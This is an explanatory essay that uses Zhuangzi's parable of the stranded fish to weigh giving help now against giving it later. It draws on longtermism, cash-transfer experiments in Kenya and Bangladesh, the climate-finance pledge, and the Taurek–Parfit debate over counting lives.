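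*The Philanthropist's Paradox*, a forum post from 2017, considers a giver who thinks that only people alive now count. To this giver, a donation made in two hundred years does no good, however large it has grown. But waiting fifty years might be worthwhile if the money doubles and can go to people who were already alive at the start. So even on this view, giving at once is not always best. It depends on whether the same people can still benefit, as they could from Mencius's bridges but not from the river scheme.

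A more recent post, *Two arguments against patient philanthropy* (2025), asks why the donor, rather than the recipients, should invest the money. Suppose a donor gives $10 billion to poor people now, through the charity GiveDirectly, and they put it in an index fund that grows by 7% a year. By 2126 they and their heirs would have $8.68 trillion. If waiting is a good idea, the recipients can do it themselves. If they would rather buy food or a roof, that is some evidence of what the money is worth to them today. Zhuang Zhou could likewise have lent out the marquis's grain at interest, but he would presumably have chosen to eat it.

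The argument is strong if the donor means to help people who are poor now. It is weaker if the donor cares equally about people who will be poor in 2126, because today's recipients have no particular reason to save for strangers. The formula also has the awkward implication that a donor should never give, because if waiting fifty years beats giving now and the rates stay the same, waiting fifty-one years is better still.

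### Strong longtermism

The philosopher Hilary Greaves and MacAskill make the most ambitious case for the distant future in *The Case for Strong Longtermism* (2021). They argue that in the most important decisions people face today, such as how to spend money or choose a career, "every option that is near-best overall is near-best for the far future". They also argue that each such option does much more good in the far future, which they define as roughly everything more than a century away, than in the near future. Greaves and her co-editors Jacob Barrett and David Thorstad included the paper in *Essays on Longtermism* (2025), a collection by supporters and critics.

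The argument depends mostly on how many people may one day exist. If humanity lasts as long as a typical mammal species, it has about 200,000 years left. At ten billion births a century, that makes 20 trillion people. An act that cut the chance of early extinction by one in a billion would save, on average, 20,000 lives. Greaves and MacAskill compare schemes of this kind with bednets against malaria, which they use as a rough ceiling on how much good a given sum can do in the near term. They conclude that the same money does more good when spent on the far future.

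This is a claim about which options are best. Greaves and MacAskill distinguish it from a second claim, that far-future effects also matter most to what we ought to do, and they defend both. Someone could accept the first and still hold that a passer-by owes the fish water. The argument may also apply less widely than it seems to. Greaves and Tarsney (2023), in *Minimal and Expansive Longtermism*, note that the standard case rests on a small set of risks and choices, and they ask how much further it extends. Whether to give the fish water is not obviously one of those choices.

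The fish objects that the promised help will come too late for it, and the same objection applies to longtermism. Hardly anyone who needs help today will be alive in a century, so the benefits that longtermists use to justify their priorities will go to other people. MacAskill has compared humanity to an imprudent teenager, whose choices matter mainly because they affect the rest of his life. But the teenager will live to enjoy the results, like the man who dries his mugwort in good time, whereas most of the people longtermists count have not been born.

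Longtermists who worry about extinction agree with the fish in one respect, though. Humanity as a whole may have a deadline, and money that arrives after an extinction is as useless as a river that arrives after the fish has died. A longtermist who thinks the danger is close therefore has a reason to spend now, and h should include the chance of extinction along with theft and bad trustees. Preventing a catastrophe this century would also save people who are already alive.

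Stefan Riedener, a philosopher with a chapter in the 2025 collection, disputes the assumption that we should care as much about people in the far future as about our contemporaries. He rejects the usual ways of discounting later lives as either unjustified or too weak to defeat the case for longtermism. He argues instead that equal concern would make our lives less authentic and less meaningful. This objection is about what longtermism would do to the giver, whereas the fish's complaint is that it will die before the help arrives.

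## Where the two sides part, and the evidence

### Deadlines in Kenya and Bangladesh

Not everyone who asks for help faces a deadline, and some deadlines are sharper than others. The best evidence comes from programmes that gave many people the same help at different times.

Walker, Shankar and colleagues (2025), in *Can Cash Transfers Save Lives?*, studied a programme in western Kenya in which GiveDirectly gave poor households $1,000 each, about three-quarters of what such a household spends in a year. The money came in three payments over eight months, mostly in 2015 and 2016. A random draw determined which of 653 villages took part, and in 2023 fieldworkers asked women in all of them about their children's births and deaths. In the households that received money, 48% fewer babies died before their first birthday, or about 20 fewer deaths per 1,000 births than the 40 per 1,000 in villages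 without the programme.

The gain depended heavily on when the money came. If the eight months of payments included the month of the birth, deaths fell by 39.7 per 1,000. If the payments came before the pregnancy began, they made essentially no difference. Walker and colleagues found no real benefit even when the last payment came four to twelve months before the birth, when many of the women were already pregnant. They infer that the families had not saved much of the money. Money that first arrived after the baby's first month also did little. A small trial in Rwanda seemed to find a large benefit for children already born, but that result rests on 13 deaths in one group and two in the other.

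Help can also come too early. The fish complains only about lateness, but a dipper of water poured into the rut a week before the fish arrived would have dried up by then.

The mothers' behaviour suggests why the birth month mattered. The share of births in hospital, where care costs far more than at a local clinic, rose from 44% to about 64%. In the three months before and after a birth, women who received money cut their work by about 24 hours a week, roughly half their usual hours. Causes connected with the birth itself accounted for more than half of the fall in deaths.

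The result about timing is less secure than the main one. Because the payments ran for eight months, many babies count in more than one timing group, so the figure for the birth month includes some effect of money that came just before or after. Walker and colleagues had planned a different calculation, which estimated the effects of all the timings together. They replaced it because it implied that cash increased deaths at every stage, which contradicted the experiment's main result. They had a good reason, since econometricians have shown that calculations of this kind can be badly biased, but a method chosen after the planned one failed deserves less trust. Every household also got the same $1,000, so nobody can tell from this experiment whether $100 in the right month would have saved as many babies, which is the question that matters most to a defender of the dipper.

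The deadline was less strict in Bangladesh. In July 2020, forecasters predicted an extreme flood on the Jamuna River, and the World Food Programme sent 4,500 taka, enough for about two weeks of food, by phone to each of 23,434 very poor households. The money arrived on average a week before the water peaked where they lived, whereas similar aid after the 2019 flood arrived about 100 days after the peak. Pople, Hill and colleagues (2026), in *The Importance of Being Early?*, compared the recipients with households on the same lists that got nothing because they had no working account with the one payment company the programme used.

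Of the households that did not receive the money, 29% went at least one whole day without food during the flood. Recipients were 62% less likely to do so, which works out at about 11%. Three months later, 84% of recipients' children had eaten three meals the day before, compared with 80% of children in the other households. Two months after that, the difference in children's meals had disappeared, though adults in the recipient households were still eating better.

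This was not a randomised experiment. The recipients had slightly more schooling, and Pople and colleagues had no data on anyone's income or wealth before the flood. The figures on days without food depend on what people remembered five months later. The payment may have worked partly as a warning, since 40% of the households without it said they had received no early warning.

Pople and colleagues compared early money with no money, and they say they cannot compare early money with money given after the flood. As the closest substitute, they compared villages where the water peaked on different days. Each extra day of notice seemed to improve children's meals and adults' satisfaction with life a little, but neither result holds up after correcting for the number of outcomes tested. The abstract of an earlier version of the study, *The Importance of Being Early* (Pople, Hill and colleagues,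 2024), included the benefit of acting a day earlier, but the 2026 abstract does not.

A family that went hungry in July could still use money in October, whereas the fish would be dead before the promised water arrived. Money in October was too late to prevent hunger in July or to help the family move its goats before the flood, but it could still buy food or replace a goat. Because late help kept some of its value for the family, a large enough sum in October could be better than two weeks' food money in July. A baby who dies at birth is much closer to the fish, because later aid cannot help the baby at all.

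### What the dipper costs the river

Even when help must arrive by a definite time, someone might refuse to give the dipper of water because doing so would interfere with bringing the river. How much would it have to interfere to justify refusing?

Suppose the river scheme would save 1,000 other fish, and a dipper of water saves the one in the rut for certain. Let d be the amount by which giving the dipper lowers the scheme's chance of success. The expected loss is then 1,000 × d fish and the gain is one fish, so the dipper is worth giving as long as

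1,000 × d < 1, or d < 0.001.

That is 0.1 percentage points. If stopping by the road lowers the scheme's chance of success by 0.01 points, the expected loss is a tenth of a fish, and Zhuang Zhou should stop. If it lowers the chance by a whole point, perhaps because he might miss his audience with the king of Yue, the expected loss is ten fish, and he should walk on.

No one could measure differences this small. An experimenter would need nearly four million river schemes in which the traveller stopped to give a dipper of water, and as many in which he didn't, to detect a drop of 0.1 percentage points from an even chance of success. Zhuang Zhou has to judge from what stopping involves, which is two litres of water and a few minutes on a weeks-long journey.

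The break-even point is one divided by the number of fish the scheme would save, so it shrinks as the scheme grows. For the 20 trillion future people in Greaves and MacAskill's argument, it would be one in 20 trillion. Almost any good deed might lower the scheme's chances by more than that, but it might just as easily raise them by more than that, for instance by winning the giver a useful friend, and nobody has any idea which.

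The calculation assumes that one dipper is enough, which favors giving it. If the fish needs forty-five dippers before it can reach open water, the 0.1 points must cover all of them, leaving about 0.002 points for each. Having many stranded fish along the road weakens the case for stopping less than it might seem to, since each stop saves another fish. The case weakens more if each stop sets back the main task more than the last, as it would for a minister who gave so many lifts across the river that he had no time left to govern.

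Neither ancient version describes the marquis as short of grain, and in the *Shuoyuan* he had plenty to send. Giving Zhuangzi a sack from his store would hardly have delayed the revenue from his fief.

Poor families are more likely to face a real conflict between urgent needs and future gains, because the same money has to cover both. In the Kenyan villages, infant deaths fell mainly in the households that researchers predicted would gain least in possessions and spending a year and a half later. Walker and colleagues suggest that some families had to choose between a safer birth and an investment that would have raised their income. That is plausible, since a woman who rests for three months is not earning. But the families with the smallest predicted gains also tended to be the poorest, whose babies were most at risk to begin with, so the pattern is only suggestive.

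### What a promise is worth

In 2009 the developed countries promised to raise $100 billion a year by 2020 to help developing countries limit climate change and adapt to it. They met the target two years late, in 2022, when the total rose to $115.9 billion from just under $90 billion in 2021, according to the OECD's *Developed countries materially surpassed their USD 100 billion climate finance commitment* (2024). The latest figures, in the OECD's *Developed countries exceed USD 100 billion climate finance goal* (2026), are $132.8 billion for 2023 and $136.7 billion for 2024. Governments had meanwhile extended the pledge to 2025, and the OECD does not expect to have data for that year before 2027.

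The rich countries kept the promise two years late and then went well past it, which is a better record than the fish's complaint would suggest. The record looks weaker in real terms, because the pledge had no adjustment for inflation. At US consumer prices, the $136.7 billion of 2024 was worth about $93 billion in 2009 money.

The mix of public and private climate finance has also changed. Free Malaysia Today's *Rich nations topped US$100bil climate finance goal again in 2023, 2024* (2026) reports that public finance fell by 2.6% in 2024, to $101.6 billion, while private finance rose by a third. The campaign group Eurodad complains in *OECD climate finance report confirms increasing reliance on private sector and loans* that the growth has not come from governments' direct public funding. Despite the growth, low-income countries received $9.6 billion in 2024, less than in 2022, according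 to the OECD.

The totals don't record what anyone went without in 2020 and 2021, so they don't measure the harm done by the delay. They also cover only one promise, which was unusually public. An international organisation counted the money every year, whereas nobody monitored the marquis's promise of gold. In November 2024 governments agreed on a new, larger goal of at least $300 billion a year by 2035.

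A promise can be useful before anyone keeps it, if people believe it and can plan around it. *Universal Basic Income* (Banerjee, Faye and colleagues, 2023) reports an unusually direct test, again in rural Kenya and with GiveDirectly, of which two of the researchers are unpaid directors. In 44 villages, GiveDirectly promised every adult about $0.75 a day for 12 years. In another 80, it promised the same amount for two years. Villages were assigned at random, and 100 got nothing. When surveyors came shortly before the two years were up, households in the first two groups had received almost exactly the same amount, about $1,935 on average, but those in the first group expected ten more years of payments.

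Villages that got nothing had about 73 businesses each, including farms. Villages promised payments for 12 years had 9.9 more, and those promised payments for two years had 3.4 more. Banerjee and colleagues think people who expected the payments to continue had more reason to save up for something large, such as the stock for a shop. Spending on everyday consumption rose less in the 12-year villages, which fits that explanation, but the difference could easily be chance.

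The difference in businesses could also be chance. If the longer promise had no effect, a gap at least this big would turn up about 12% of the time, or 6% counting only gaps in the direction the researchers expected. They had warned that the experiment was too small for reliable comparisons between the groups receiving money. In another 71 villages, each adult received the value of the two years' payments almost at once. Those villages gained 14.7 businesses, significantly more than the two-year group, so the promise of another decade did no better than receiving the money up front.

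This evidence gives the marquis little support. The Kenyans with the 12-year promise were also getting money every month, enough for basic food, and could save some of it while they waited, whereas Zhuang Zhou had only a promise. He might have borrowed grain against it if a merchant trusted the marquis, but the fish could not borrow water from anyone, and household borrowing did not rise in the Kenyan villages with the 12-year promise.

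### One death and many rescues

People would still disagree about what Zhuang Zhou should do even if the facts were all settled: the fish will die today, the river will certainly come and save 1,000 others, and he cannot provide both water now and the river later.

In "Should the Numbers Count?" (1977), the philosopher John Taurek imagines a drug that can save either one man, who needs all of it, or five other people, who need a fifth each. Most people would save the five, but Taurek would toss a coin to give all six an equal chance. He argues that each person stands to lose only their own life, so the one man stands to lose as much as any of the five, and nobody suffers the loss of five lives. On this view, each person has a separate claim to help, and adding the five claims together doesn't give anyone a bigger claim.

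Derek Parfit replied in "Innumerate Ethics" (1978) that we save the larger number because we give everyone equal weight: "Each counts for one. That is why more count for more." If saving one fish matters, saving a second adds just as much, and a thousand rescues outweigh one death. Parfit can still accept that the fish in the rut has lost everything and gets nothing in return.

Taurek's view helps the fish less than it may seem to, because it gives the fish an even chance of the water but no right to it. An even chance is still much better than being counted as one against a thousand. Parfit's view is uncomfortable too, since it could let a planner pass by every stranded fish if the planned river were big enough.

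The disagreement also affects the break-even calculation, which adds up small risks to a thousand fish. If giving the dipper of water lowers the scheme's chance of success by one percentage point, Parfit's way of counting gives an expected loss of ten fish, so giving it is a mistake. Someone who compares the fish one at a time would give the water, because one fish will certainly die without it, while each of the thousand loses a one-in-a-hundred chance of living. But if the scheme then fails because of the dipper, a thousand fish die, and each has as strong a complaint as the one in the rut. Taurek's drug case involves no such risk, so it doesn't settle whether to compare the fish's risks beforehand or their losses afterward.

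An experiment can show how many live under each plan, but Taurek and Parfit could agree on that number and still disagree about the choice. A survey showing which view is more popular wouldn't settle their disagreement either.

The same gap appears in Walker and colleagues' figures. Even if GiveDirectly had targeted its cash at women in late pregnancy, preventing one child's death would have cost about $39,000, while the charity evaluator GiveWell estimates that malaria medicine saves a life for $4,304. But the cash also lets families eat better and brings business to their neighbours, so Walker and colleagues have to put a money value on a life to compare the two. The cash does more good if that value is below about $11,500, and the medicine does more if it is above. Most estimates based on what people in similarly poor places pay to reduce their risk of death are under $5,000, but GiveWell's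 weights imply about $88,000. The right value cannot be determined from the births and deaths in 653 villages, and Taurek would object to trading lives for other benefits at any value.
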